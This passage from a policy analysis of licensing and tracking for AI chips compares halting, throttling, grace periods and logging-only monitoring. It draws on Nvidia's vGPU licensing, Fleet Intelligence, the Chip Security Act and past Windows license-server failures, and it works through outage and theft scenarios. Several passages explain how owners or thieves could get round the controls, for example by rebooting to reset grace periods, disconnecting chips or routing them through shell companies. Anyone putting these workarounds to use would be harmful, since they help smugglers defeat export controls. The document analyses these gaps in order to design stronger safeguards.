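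These equivalents slightly understate what the thieves have. A thousand chips throttled to 20% speed do arithmetic only as fast as 200 chips at full speed, but if the throttle doesn't restrict main memory, they can still hold a model too large to fit on 200. This matters most to someone who has stolen a large model and wants to run it slowly.

### One slow chip in a synchronized job

The table also assumes that every chip slows down at the same time. If only one of the 10,000 chips loses its license, perhaps because of a clerical error or a reboot, the loss can be almost as large.

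The other chips have to wait for the slow one at every step. Suppose a 10,000-chip job normally takes 20 seconds per step, as Meta's 100,000-GPU system does, and nearly all of that is computing. A chip throttled to 20% speed needs 100 seconds for its share, so the other 9,999 chips stand idle for 80 of them. The whole job runs at 20% speed, and one lapsed license prevents 8,000 chip-days of lawful work per day. With the chip at 1%, each step takes 33 minutes. The slowdown is slightly smaller if the chips spend part of each step exchanging results and the throttle doesn't slow the exchange too. If the exchange takes 4 of the 20 seconds, a step with one chip at 20% takes 84 seconds.

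Throttling can do more harm than halting when an isolated license lapse hits a large job. A halted chip stops the job, but a check for silent machines, like Meta's 60-second limit, soon finds it. A throttled chip still responds, so such a check could miss it, and the job might run slowly until somebody investigates. The example cluster loses about 330 chip-days in an hour at 20% speed, compared with about 70 in a ten-minute stall to replace a halted chip.

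The chip should report the lapse to the software that runs the job, which can then replace it with a licensed spare, as it would a broken chip. The owner could instead give the slow chip a fifth of the usual work, but using a spare is simpler, especially when a single model is split across the chips. Either way, the owner gets almost nothing from the lapsed chip's remaining speed.

Throttling does help a synchronized job when all the licenses lapse together. The chips slow down equally, so none of them waits for the others, and at 20% speed the job can probably continue without a restart. At Lablup's rates, the example cluster would lose roughly 630 chip-days to unsaved work and reloading if it had to restart. At 1% speed, the steps become so long that the software would probably treat the job as dead, so the owner should save the job and stop it.

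Staggered expiry dates are still a bad idea. If the first lapse in a three-day outage slows the whole job to 20%, the job loses 24,000 chip-days, compared with 30,000 if the chips halt and 5,140 on average if the licenses expire together.

### Which lawful work survives

A chip throttled to 20% or even 1% of its normal speed can still save its work. If every part of the process slowed down in proportion, a checkpoint that took Lablup's cluster 32 seconds to write would take 160 seconds at 20% and 53 minutes at 1%. The real times would probably be shorter, because part of that time is spent on storage and networks, which the throttle does not affect. Waiting an hour is tolerable if it avoids losing everything since the last checkpoint.

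A technician can still do some diagnosis on a throttled chip, such as reading its error log, confirming its device ID and checking whether it accepts a new license. A ten-minute memory test would take 50 minutes at 20% of full speed and about 17 hours at 1%. But some faults appear only when a chip is hot and drawing full power, and a technician cannot reproduce those on a throttled chip. An owner who suspects such a fault would have to license the chip before testing it.

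Whether a throttled chatbot remains usable depends on how much it is slowed. Suppose it normally writes 50 tokens a second for each user, so that a 300-word answer takes about eight seconds. At 20% of normal speed, the answer takes 40 seconds, which is still faster than most people read, although users wait five times as long for the first word. At 1%, the answer takes 13 minutes. Even at 20%, a busy service would have to turn users away, since each answer occupies the chips for five times as long. A service that normally uses only a tenth of its capacity at night could still serve everyone overnight at that speed.

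An owner can also get around throttling by switching to a smaller model. A model a fifth the size needs roughly a fifth of the computing per token, so a chip throttled to 20% of its normal speed could run it about as fast as the full chip ran the larger model, though the answers would be poorer. Ma and colleagues note that a dangerous AI model might make the same switch, and they count that as success because the weaker model can do less harm. For a license issuer, the switch is a loophole, because thieves can run smaller models too.

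Throttling makes most work with a fixed deadline impractical. At 20% speed, a fraud check that has to finish before a card payment goes through is useless because it takes five times as long, and a six-hour overnight job takes 30 hours. A 30-day training run takes five months at 20% speed and more than eight years at 1%, so an owner would rather save the run and wait for the license.

Saving work is the most valuable use that survives throttling, and it takes little time, so a designer could briefly allow a higher speed. A chip might run at 20% for the first hour after its license lapses and at 1% after that. A large job could save its state within three minutes, and the thieves in event B would gain only about eight chip-days of computing from that hour. The chip would need a record of how much of the hour has passed, and the record would have to survive a power cut. Otherwise a thief could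 restart the chip every hour and keep it at 20% indefinitely.

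## Grace periods: how Nvidia's virtual GPU licenses run out

Nvidia already sells a licensing system for virtual GPUs that lets a machine run at full speed for a while without a license and then slows it down. One server can run many virtual machines, or simulated computers, and Nvidia's vGPU software gives each one all or part of a physical GPU. The customer owns the GPU but needs a license for each virtual machine that uses it.

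Nvidia's virtual GPU licenses are floating licenses, like the ones that solved Lablup's problem with unlicensed servers. A virtual machine takes a license from a shared pool when it boots and returns it when it shuts down.

### Twenty minutes or seven days

Nvidia's *Licensing* describes two grace periods for AI computing. A virtual machine that gets no license when it boots runs at full capability for 20 minutes, and then its computing performance drops to "an idle level". A machine that had a license but loses contact with the license server keeps its full capability for seven days by default. Either way, full capability returns as soon as the machine obtains a license. Nvidia gives no percentage for the idle level, but the term suggests a level closer to RAND's 1% than to a 20% throttle.

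The graphics versions of the software restrict an unlicensed machine in two steps, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16. If the machine still has no license 20 minutes after booting, its display drops to 15 frames per second and programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs, slow down. After 24 hours, the display drops to three frames per second and CUDA stops working.

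According to the same guide, a machine borrows a license for one day by default, and the customer can choose any period from ten minutes to seven days. The machine renews the license over the network while it runs. If it loses contact with the server, it can continue for up to a day before it warns the user that the license has expired. That is much shorter than the seven days for AI computing, but sample output for the AI version also shows a license that expires the next morning. The seven days therefore seem to be a grace period that continues after the license expires.

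Grace periods protect only machines that stay on. A machine has to reach the license server when it boots, so one that restarts during an outage probably gets 20 minutes instead of a week. Some machine in the example cluster reboots every one to three days, so during a three-day outage at least one would probably restart and slow a synchronized job to that machine's pace.

### Cloud and local license servers

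Customers can get their licenses from a server that Nvidia runs in the cloud or from one in their own data center. Nvidia manages the cloud service entirely, and customers cannot restart it when they have trouble with it. On 19 April 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported 100% uptime for the previous 90 days, but that period is too short to reveal rare outages. A service that failed for three days once every three years would show 100% uptime in more than nine out of ten such periods.

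The local server has no connection to Nvidia, so an administrator downloads a file of licenses from Nvidia's website and installs it by hand. Customers can link up to nine local servers so that another takes over if the active one fails. For a machine with no network connection, Nvidia also offers a license file that the customer installs directly on the machine.

A local server makes the customer much less dependent on Nvidia. Since release 3.4 of the license system, the file on a local server has been valid for three years from the day of download. Customers would not notice an outage at Nvidia until they needed a new file, and a refusal by Nvidia to issue one could take up to three years to have an effect.

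For AI chips, this arrangement would solve event A, the three-day outage at the issuer, but make event B much worse, because thieves who took the local server along with the chips could renew the licenses themselves until the file expired. An issuer that wanted to allow local servers would have to give them files that expire much sooner, perhaps after a week or two, and count that time as part of the chips' hold-out time.

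### Enforcement in software

Nvidia enforces these licenses through software on the customer's machines, and the GPU itself has no lock. A thief could run stolen GPUs in an ordinary server without the vGPU software and never encounter the license check. For some graphics uses, Nvidia relies on the contract alone. In those cases the software reports the product as licensed even though the machine has never obtained a license from a server.

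Nvidia guards against users setting a machine's clock back to keep its license from expiring. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026), a machine cannot get a license if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes. This rule also affects lawful customers when one of the two clocks fails to adjust for daylight saving time, a problem Nvidia labels "Not a bug".

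A grace period, like an hour at 20% speed, needs a record of elapsed time that survives a power cut. Nvidia's 20-minute period appears to have no such record, because it starts when the machine boots, according to the graphics guide. Someone who restarted a machine after every 20 minutes of use, losing five minutes each time, would keep 80% of its capability. This probably matters little to Nvidia, since few businesses would run their computers that way to save on license fees. Thieves or smugglers with no other way to use their chips would have more reason to do it.

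### The exhausted license pool

A virtual machine returns its Nvidia license as part of a normal shutdown, so if someone cuts its power, the license server still counts the license as in use. The license becomes available again after seven days, according to Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* (2025). Nvidia warns that a company can run out of licenses this way, for example if its automated tests constantly create and destroy virtual machines.

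The number of stranded licenses is the number of machines lost per day multiplied by the license length in days. Suppose a company has 200 licenses, 100 machines in regular use and a test system that creates and cuts off 40 machines a day. The 100 spare licenses run out after two and a half days. After that, any machine that boots may get no license and slow down after 20 minutes, although the company is using little more than half of its licenses.

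Nvidia recommends shorter licenses. With one-day licenses, the test system would strand 40 licenses at a time, and with one-hour licenses fewer than two. The blog terenceluk (2021) shows administrators how to change the license length and mentions one hour as a possible value. But with one-hour licenses, every working machine must renew at least once an hour, and its license lapses within an hour of losing contact with the server. Nvidia's description of the fault gives a license length of seven days, while its guide gives a default of one day. The seven-day figure may come from an older version, since a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Is it possible to remove a licensed client* gives seven days as the default.

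An administrator can also take back stranded licenses manually. Nvidia allows five bulk releases, after which the customer has to reset the limit through Nvidia's website. The limit presumably exists because the server cannot distinguish a machine that has stopped running from one that has lost its connection. If the machine is still running, releasing its license lets two machines use the same license.

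Licenses like Petrie's, which are tied to one chip, don't draw on a shared pool that could run out. But an issuer could face a similar problem if it limited how much computing an owner may have licensed at one time. When a chip loses power and forfeits five days of allowance, the issuer's records still show those days as outstanding. If the issuer counts them against the owner's limit, an owner with many power cuts could reach the limit and be unable to license more computing. But if the issuer replaces them on request, an owner could get extra allowance by claiming power cuts that never happened.

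### Rockwell's seven days

Rockwell Automation sells software for running factories, where a sudden stop can be expensive or dangerous. In *Network connectivity failure*, Rockwell promises seven days of continued operation after any failure to activate a product. Causes include a lost network connection, a user's configuration error, broken hardware and too few available licenses, which Rockwell calls activations. All products that affect running systems have this grace period. Design tools may have none, because a factory keeps running if an engineer can't open a drawing program.

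Rockwell decides who gets a grace period based on how much harm a stop would cause. An AI chip could not easily apply this rule, because it does not detect whether it is serving a hospital or training a model, and a thief would claim the more urgent use. The license issuer could apply the rule when it grants licenses, for example by giving hospitals longer ones.

Nvidia's software issues a warning when the grace period starts, every four hours while the software is running, each time it starts up, and when the period ends. That is about 40 warnings in a week of continuous operation. They matter because the software stops after a week unless somebody fixes the problem. The warnings appear as pop-up windows on Windows but only as log entries on Linux, the usual operating system for AI servers. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sent a warning every four hours would produce 60,000 warnings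 a day, so its operator would need one combined alert listing the affected chips.

Rockwell also handles dead machines differently. After a two-hour timeout, a disconnected computer's floating activation goes back to the server, while the software on that computer can continue for seven days under the grace period. Another computer can soon use the activation, but this means one activation may serve two computers for up to a week. In Nvidia's fault, a single seven-day period determined both how long a machine could keep its license and how long a dead machine kept others from using it.

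It makes sense for a grace period to cover more than server outages, because licensing can fail even when the customer's connection is working, and many failures take a person hours or days to diagnose. Nvidia's *Licensing Issues* describes customers who updated the software on their virtual machines before updating their local license server, and then could not get licenses because the old server was incompatible. Others obtained licenses on the last day of their subscription and could not renew them. Nvidia also had to fix a fault in an earlier version of the license server that prevented machines from obtaining or renewing licenses.

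### Outage tolerance and unlicensed use

A grace period can protect owners against outages, and so can renewing before the license expires. Suppose each license lasts L days from delivery, the owner starts trying to renew it m days before it expires, and the grace period lasts G days. Each new license replaces the old one.

The chip has L days left just after a renewal and m days left when the next one is due. The worst moment for an outage to begin is just as a renewal is due. The chip then has m days of license and G days of grace:

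guaranteed outage tolerance = m + G

Thieves do best if they take the chip just after a renewal. If its allowance survives the power cut and the issuer grants no further license, they can use it at full speed for

longest unlicensed use = L + G

With a seven-day license and a seven-day grace period, if the owner renews only at expiry (m = 0), the chip keeps working through outages of up to seven days, and a thief can use it for up to 14 days. If the owner starts renewing four days before expiry, the chip can work through outages of up to 11 days, but the thief's maximum is still 14.

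| License length L | Early renewal m | Grace G | Guaranteed outage tolerance | Longest unlicensed use | Average stolen work in event B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | 7 days | 3,500 chip-days |
| 7 days | 0 days | 7 days | 7 days | 14 days | 10,500 chip-days |
| 7 days | 4 days | 7 days | 11 days | 14 days | 12,500 chip-days |
| 7 days | 0 days | 3 days | 3 days | 10 days | 6,500 chip-days |
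| 7 days | 3 days | 0 days | 3 days | 7 days | 5,000 chip-days |
| 4 days | 3 days | 0 days | 3 days | 4 days | 3,500 chip-days |

The last column is for 1,000 chips stolen at a random time. Early renewal gives thieves more time on average, because a chip that renews early never has fewer than m days left. Thieves get an average of (L + m)/2 + G days, so renewing a day earlier adds half a day and each day of grace adds a full day.

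Owners can therefore protect themselves against event A by renewing early, which helps thieves less than a grace period would. Either three days of grace or renewal three days before expiry would prevent all loss in a three-day outage, but early renewal gives thieves an average of 5,000 chip-days, compared with 6,500 under the grace period. Even renewing two days early would cut lawful owners' average loss from about 6,400 chip-days per outage to 1,000.

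The issuer can improve on this by also shortening the license. With a four-day license that the owner renews every day, the chips still work through a three-day outage, and thieves can use stolen chips for no longer on average than with seven-day licenses renewed at expiry. Renewing daily instead of weekly would require the issuer to sign seven times as many licenses for Petrie's circuit design, and would use up the fuses in his firmware design seven times as fast.

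No combination of settings can keep an owner working through an outage for longer than it would let a thief use a stolen chip, because the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a theft. The two formulas differ by L − m, the time between renewals, which more frequent renewals can bring close to zero but not below it. An owner whose renewal the issuer has refused can also keep working for as long as a thief could.

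A long license can take the place of a grace period. GE's industrial software lets customers set a license period from seven to 54 days, with a default of 21 (*Modifying Lease Expiry Period*). A customer who renewed a 21-day license every week could keep working through a two-week outage without a grace period. Nvidia's licenses last one day, so a machine never has more than a day left, however early it renews. Tolerating an outage of several days therefore requires a grace period.

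The formulas need a correction for Petrie's chips, which add each new allowance to whatever is left. If the owner renews a seven-day license four days early, the chip holds 11 days of allowance, and the longest unlicensed use becomes L + m + G. In the worst case, early renewal then adds as much unlicensed use as a grace period of the same length. A designer could avoid this by capping the meter at seven days, however many licenses the owner loads. The designer would also have to prevent the chip from storing spare licenses, or the owner could load them one after another.

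If the allowance does not survive a power cut, thieves who unplug the chips lose the L in the formula. They should also lose the G, so a chip should get a grace period only if it has held a valid license since it was last switched on. Nvidia's seven-day grace period roughly follows this rule, but the 20 minutes it allows after every boot do not.

### Whether the cause should matter

A designer might want to give a chip more time when it cannot reach the license server than when the server refuses it a license. Nvidia's software can sometimes distinguish the two cases. In sample logs from 2018 in Nvidia's guide, a machine that cannot reach the server tries again every 12 to 18 seconds. Another machine reaches a server with no licenses left, records the reason and tries again about every 100 seconds. Both machines are newly booted, and according to the guide, both have 20 minutes before the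 slowdown.

A short grace period makes sense for a first activation because the chip is not yet doing any work and a technician is probably nearby. An AI chip may not need one if the owner can obtain its license before installing the chip. Without a grace period, though, the owner cannot bring replacement chips into service during an outage.

A lost connection is the best reason for a longer grace period, because the owner may have done nothing wrong and cannot fix the server. It is also the easiest cause to fake. If a chip ran for seven days after losing its connection but halted at once on a signed refusal, an owner who expected a refusal could disconnect the chip to get the seven days. The immediate halt would then affect only owners who let the refusal reach the chip, including some who were refused because of a clerical error.

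The issuer can still treat owners differently because, unlike the chip, it usually knows why it is refusing to renew a license. It could sign a final two-day license for an owner whose paperwork is out of date, giving them time to save running jobs and appeal, but sign nothing for chips reported stolen. An owner has good reason to deliver such a license to the chip. A final license does not help during an outage, when the issuer cannot deliver anything, so the chip must already have enough authorized time to last through the outage before it begins.

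## Logging only: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

A chip that only logs a lapse keeps working at full speed. Someone has to notice the record, decide that it matters and pursue whoever holds the chip. The nearest commercial example is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-center GPUs. It issues no licenses, so the equivalent of a lapse is a report showing a chip in the wrong place, or a missing report.

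### What Fleet Intelligence records

The owner installs a small background program, which Nvidia calls an agent, on each server with GPUs. The agent sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia (2026), the service monitors power, temperature, how busy the chips and their memory are, hardware errors, and whether all servers have the same drivers and firmware. The owner sees an inventory on a web page, grouped by site, with an alert when a reading such as temperature crosses a threshold. Most of this is for maintenance. The agent is open source, so owners can check what it sends.

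An owner could make up an inventory, so the service also uses attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about itself with a private key that never leaves it. The signature proves that the statement came from that chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service does this for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the hardware, because Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s.

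To estimate location, Nvidia planned to time the messages between a chip and its own servers, an Nvidia official told reporters in December 2025, according to TRT World. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a reply takes sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Southern China is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply does not show where the chip is. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, and a computer closer to the server cannot answer for the chip without the chip's private key.

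These checks are cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or up to $12.5 million a year. Spread across 100,000 chips, the $12.5 million would come to $125 per chip per year.

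### When the reports stop

A chip that stops reporting keeps computing. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the agent only reads data and the service cannot switch a GPU off. This suits Nvidia, which publicly opposes kill switches and has faced questions from Chinese regulators about backdoors.

Reports can stop because the agent crashed, the network failed, a technician took the server away for repair, the owner uninstalled the agent or somebody stole the chip. A person can telephone the site to find out why, which a chip cannot do before halting. But there would be many calls to make. In ByteDance's three-month job, operators removed machines about five times every three days. With eight chips to a server, at least 13 chips would stop reporting on an average day in a cluster about the size of the example.

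If 1,000 chips disappeared in one night, the loss would stand out, but an employee who stole one server a week might go unnoticed. The owner or an auditor would have to follow up on each chip that stops reporting until it reports again or someone confirms that it was returned to the manufacturer or sent to a scrapyard.

### A requirement for some foreign cloud providers

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service, and Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia must now enroll if they want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so the service is harder for these providers to decline.

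On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery, and that the service already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

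That is ten times the size of the example cluster, but fewer than the hundreds of thousands of chips Nvidia operates in its own cloud. TecnoAndroid points out that the figure shows how widely customers have adopted the service, not how well it catches diverted chips. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and did not explain how auditors would verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also disclosed no penalties for providers that fail to comply.

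A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every location check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. New Commerce Department rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. To enforce them, officials need to know who the provider's customers are.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require some form of verification for exported AI chips. Versions of the bill differ in strictness. The Senate version published in 2025 would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require that the chips it covers have a location verification mechanism.

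The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the new urgency to an indictment a week earlier accusing a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The committee's version allows a year instead of 180 days. It also accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including a location signal from the chip and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and its choice would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, but only as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

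ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* adds that this version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Existing business practices can count as a security mechanism, and the Secretary can waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness. In early December 2026, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, still described the bill as requiring chipmakers to track their chips' locations, a description that fits the 2025 text better.

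The provision that matters most for logging is the duty to notify the government. Under a 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee, anyone authorized to export a chip must promptly notify the government of credible information that the chip is in the wrong place, has gone to a different user, or has been tampered with, for example to fake its location. A chip that merely stops reporting might not count as credible information of any of these, so an exporter could argue that it need not notify anyone. The draft gives the Secretary a year to settle the reporting rules, which could close this gap.

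The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to study more safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorized transfer, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Chip licenses would be an obvious safeguard to study, but the study would not require anyone to use them.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows the date of an inspection can move evidence off the site beforehand, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and surprise inspections need not take much work. If 1,000 of 10,000 chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips chosen at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 to have roughly the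 same chance. Attestation also helps, because it prevents the owner from substituting someone else's chips for the missing ones.

The law would not pay for many inspectors. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the law would cost the government about $12 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2031, or roughly $2 million a year.

As of 3 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was still a bill. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House passed its version in July, a week after a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for including a group of chip bills, according to Political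 Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Foster's boot lock

In 2025, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, one of the bill's cosponsors, wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from booting, which would be a form of halting. By "unlicensed" he presumably meant chips without a valid export license. To enforce this, each chip would need a signed message confirming that it may run, which would be very close to a chip license.

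A boot lock acts only when a chip starts up. In event B, the thieves have to switch off the 1,000 chips to move them, so they could not use them afterwards unless the chips still held a valid message. A running cluster would continue through an outage at the issuer, but any server that rebooted might stay down until the outage ended. Under the committee's version of the bill, both the stolen chips and the rebooted servers would start normally.

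The dispute over feasibility has mostly concerned tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Even if Foster is right, a boot lock might not be as easy to implement, because it also has to withstand someone trying to break it.

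### From an alert to a sanction

Fleet Intelligence alerts the chips' owner first. This works well for theft, since an owner whose chips are stolen will call the police, but badly for smuggling, where the owner on paper may be the smuggler. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, so a customer could see that its chips had moved without Nvidia seeing it.

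The case then has to reach the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. It can get there through an audit, a report from the seller or a tip. Transformer describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

The strength of the evidence depends on what the chip last reported. A signed reply that could only have come from near a server in China would be strong evidence, since it identifies the chip and rules out its authorized location. But a careful smuggler would disconnect the chip before moving it, leaving investigators with only its last confirmed location and the date it stopped reporting. They would still know which company to ask and which building to inspect, and finding the racks empty would strengthen the evidence considerably.

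Reports also affect the seller's legal position. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, the Senate Banking Committee points out that a company can break export rules by aiding someone else's violation, and that several of the rules depend on what the company knows about the buyer and the intended use. A seller who receives a report from a country where the chip should not be can no longer claim ignorance. Sellers therefore have a reason to leave the data with their customers, though US export rules treat deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge.

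Penalties can be criminal or commercial. US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 they charged three people over chips worth billions of dollars. Nvidia can impose a commercial penalty without a trial by refusing a provider partner status and preferred access to its chips.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, gives some idea of how long enforcement takes. By November 2026, American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating it for more than a year over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had counted all its GPUs there. In April, while the authorities were still gathering evidence, Megaspeed's data-center landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of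 capacity to another customer.

A second bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It would also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee who has seen chips leave the building can report it even if the chips send no data. But the 60-day deadline applies only to opening the investigation, and the chips would keep running while it continued.

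### Stolen chips at full speed

In event A, the three-day outage at the issuer, chips that are only logged keep running without interruption. The only loss is a gap in the records, which the chips could fill afterwards if they stored their reports. A theft during the outage might go unnoticed for up to three days longer.

In event B, 1,000 stolen chips do 1,000 chip-days of work every day until someone recovers them. The table counts this work from the moment the licenses lapse, after which a chip that halts would do none.

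| Time until recovery | Logging only | Throttling to 20% | Throttling to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7,000 chip-days | 1,400 chip-days | 70 chip-days |
| 60 days | 60,000 chip-days | 12,000 chip-days | 600 chip-days |
| 1 year | 365,000 chip-days | 73,000 chip-days | 3,650 chip-days |

If the stolen chips take a year to recover, the thieves get as much work from them as the whole example cluster does in 36 days. If the cluster's chips halt during an average three-day outage, the lawful owner loses about 6,430 chip-days. The thieves therefore gain about as much computing from one such theft as the owner loses in 57 outages.

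If thefts are small, however, logging wastes or gives away fewer chip-days than halting. With one three-day outage a year, this is true as long as thieves hold fewer than about 18 of the 10,000 chips on average. A year's use of 18 stolen chips comes to about 6,570 chip-days, roughly the same as the loss from one outage. The same is true if stolen chips are recovered quickly. For 1,000 stolen chips, the break-even recovery time is 6.4 days, as it is with throttling.

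In event C, the issuer's refusal has no direct effect on the chips. If the issuer is also the supplier, it can still withhold new chips, replacements and support. Suppose 5% of the owner's chips fail permanently each year and the supplier replaces none of them. The owner loses 500 chips by the end of the first year, or about 91,000 chip-days if the failures come at a steady rate. If the whole cluster were halted that year, the owner would lose 3.65 million chip-days, 40 times as many. The refusal would do more harm if the owner depended on security updates or planned to expand, but the owner would have time to appeal or find another supplier.

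### When a record is enough

A record deters an owner who expects to be punished and has something to lose. Suppose misusing 1,000 chips is worth $2 per chip per hour, or about $17.5 million a year. If the owner thinks there is a one-in-four chance of punishment, the penalty has to exceed about $70 million for a year of misuse to lose money on average. A fine or the loss of its chip supply can cost a large cloud company that much. Such a company also has offices, staff and bank accounts that a court can reach, so logging may be all that an issuer needs for this kind of owner.

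Logging alone is not enough if the owner can disappear. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China. The shell company then vanishes. American officials cannot collect a $70 million fine from a company with no assets, or seize chips from a data center in China. The shipments can be as large as 10,000 GPUs, the size of the example cluster.

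A record is also not enough if the harm comes before the sanction. Someone who wants to train one model needs the chips only until the training ends. A 30-day run on 10,000 smuggled chips would finish before the 60-day deadline for opening an investigation. Even if officials later recovered every chip, the owner could already have copied the trained model elsewhere.

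## Four expiries and server faults that stopped lawful work

Where a record is not enough, an issuer needs a chip that halts or slows down, and such a chip will sometimes interrupt a lawful owner's work by mistake. No license system for AI chips has run at scale, so evidence about these mistakes has to come from other technology. In four incidents between 2007 and 2025, a faulty server or a forgotten expiry date disabled products that customers were using lawfully. The incidents show how such systems fail but not how often, because license checks that work go unreported.

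### Windows, August 2007

In 2007, copies of Windows had to pass two checks on Microsoft's servers: activation soon after installation, and validation from time to time to confirm that the copy was genuine. On Friday 24 August, staff accidentally put unfinished code on the servers that did both, according to Microsoft's *So what happened?*. The servers did not yet have a recent change to the encryption of product keys, and they began to refuse genuine copies.

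Staff removed the code, which fixed activation in less than 30 minutes. They expected this to fix validation too, but they lacked the monitoring to see that it hadn't. Microsoft's *Update on Validation Issues* says the validation problem lasted from about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday to about 11:15 a.m. on Saturday, almost 20 hours. Fewer than 12,000 computers failed validation.

Those computers kept running and could still download security updates. They lost some visual effects, a feature that speeds up the computer, optional updates and part of the built-in protection against spyware, and they displayed a message that the copy was not genuine. Even this mild penalty wasted some people's working time. A comment under Microsoft's *Validation Issue Fix* (2007) quotes a customer who could not download a database patch before a demonstration on Monday. A software consultant in Germany wrote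 to Microsoft that he had spent two hours looking for the fault and had wrongly accused his son of stealing his license key. Once the servers were working again, each owner had to revalidate the copy on Microsoft's website.

Microsoft says it designed validation to pass every computer when the servers were down, so an outage would have done less harm than these wrong answers. A computer with no internet connection was therefore better off that weekend than one with a working connection. The August fault did not test Microsoft's claim, because the servers kept responding. The design also applied only to validation. According to Softpedia's *Windows Vista Reduced Functionality Mode Triggers*, copies that relied on a key management server for activation lost functions if they could not reach one within 210 days.

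One commenter asked why Microsoft had not disconnected the servers while it repaired them. By Microsoft's account of the design, that would have worked. It would not work for chips like Petrie's, which need a new license whether the server refuses the request or doesn't respond. But a wrong refusal would also take longer to disrupt such a chip, because the chip keeps its existing allowance. An owner who starts renewing three days early could get wrong refusals for 20 hours and lose nothing, as long as the system keeps retrying. If the system treated the first refusal as final, someone would have to renew 10,000 chips by hand.

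In December 2007, Microsoft announced that it would remove "reduced functionality mode", which suspended a number of features, from Windows Vista (Microsoft, 2007). Unactivated copies would instead keep all their functions and show reminders. *Taking the next step with Windows Vista SP1* describes a 15-second delay at login and a desktop background that turns black every hour. For a chip, the equivalent change would be from throttling to something close to logging only.

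The August fault may have contributed to this retreat, but it did not put any computer into reduced functionality mode, and Microsoft credits feedback from customers and partners without mentioning the fault. The retreat is also weak evidence for being lenient with AI chips, because an unlicensed copy of Windows costs Microsoft a sale at most, and a black desktop would not deter a smuggler with 1,000 chips.

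### VMware, August 2008

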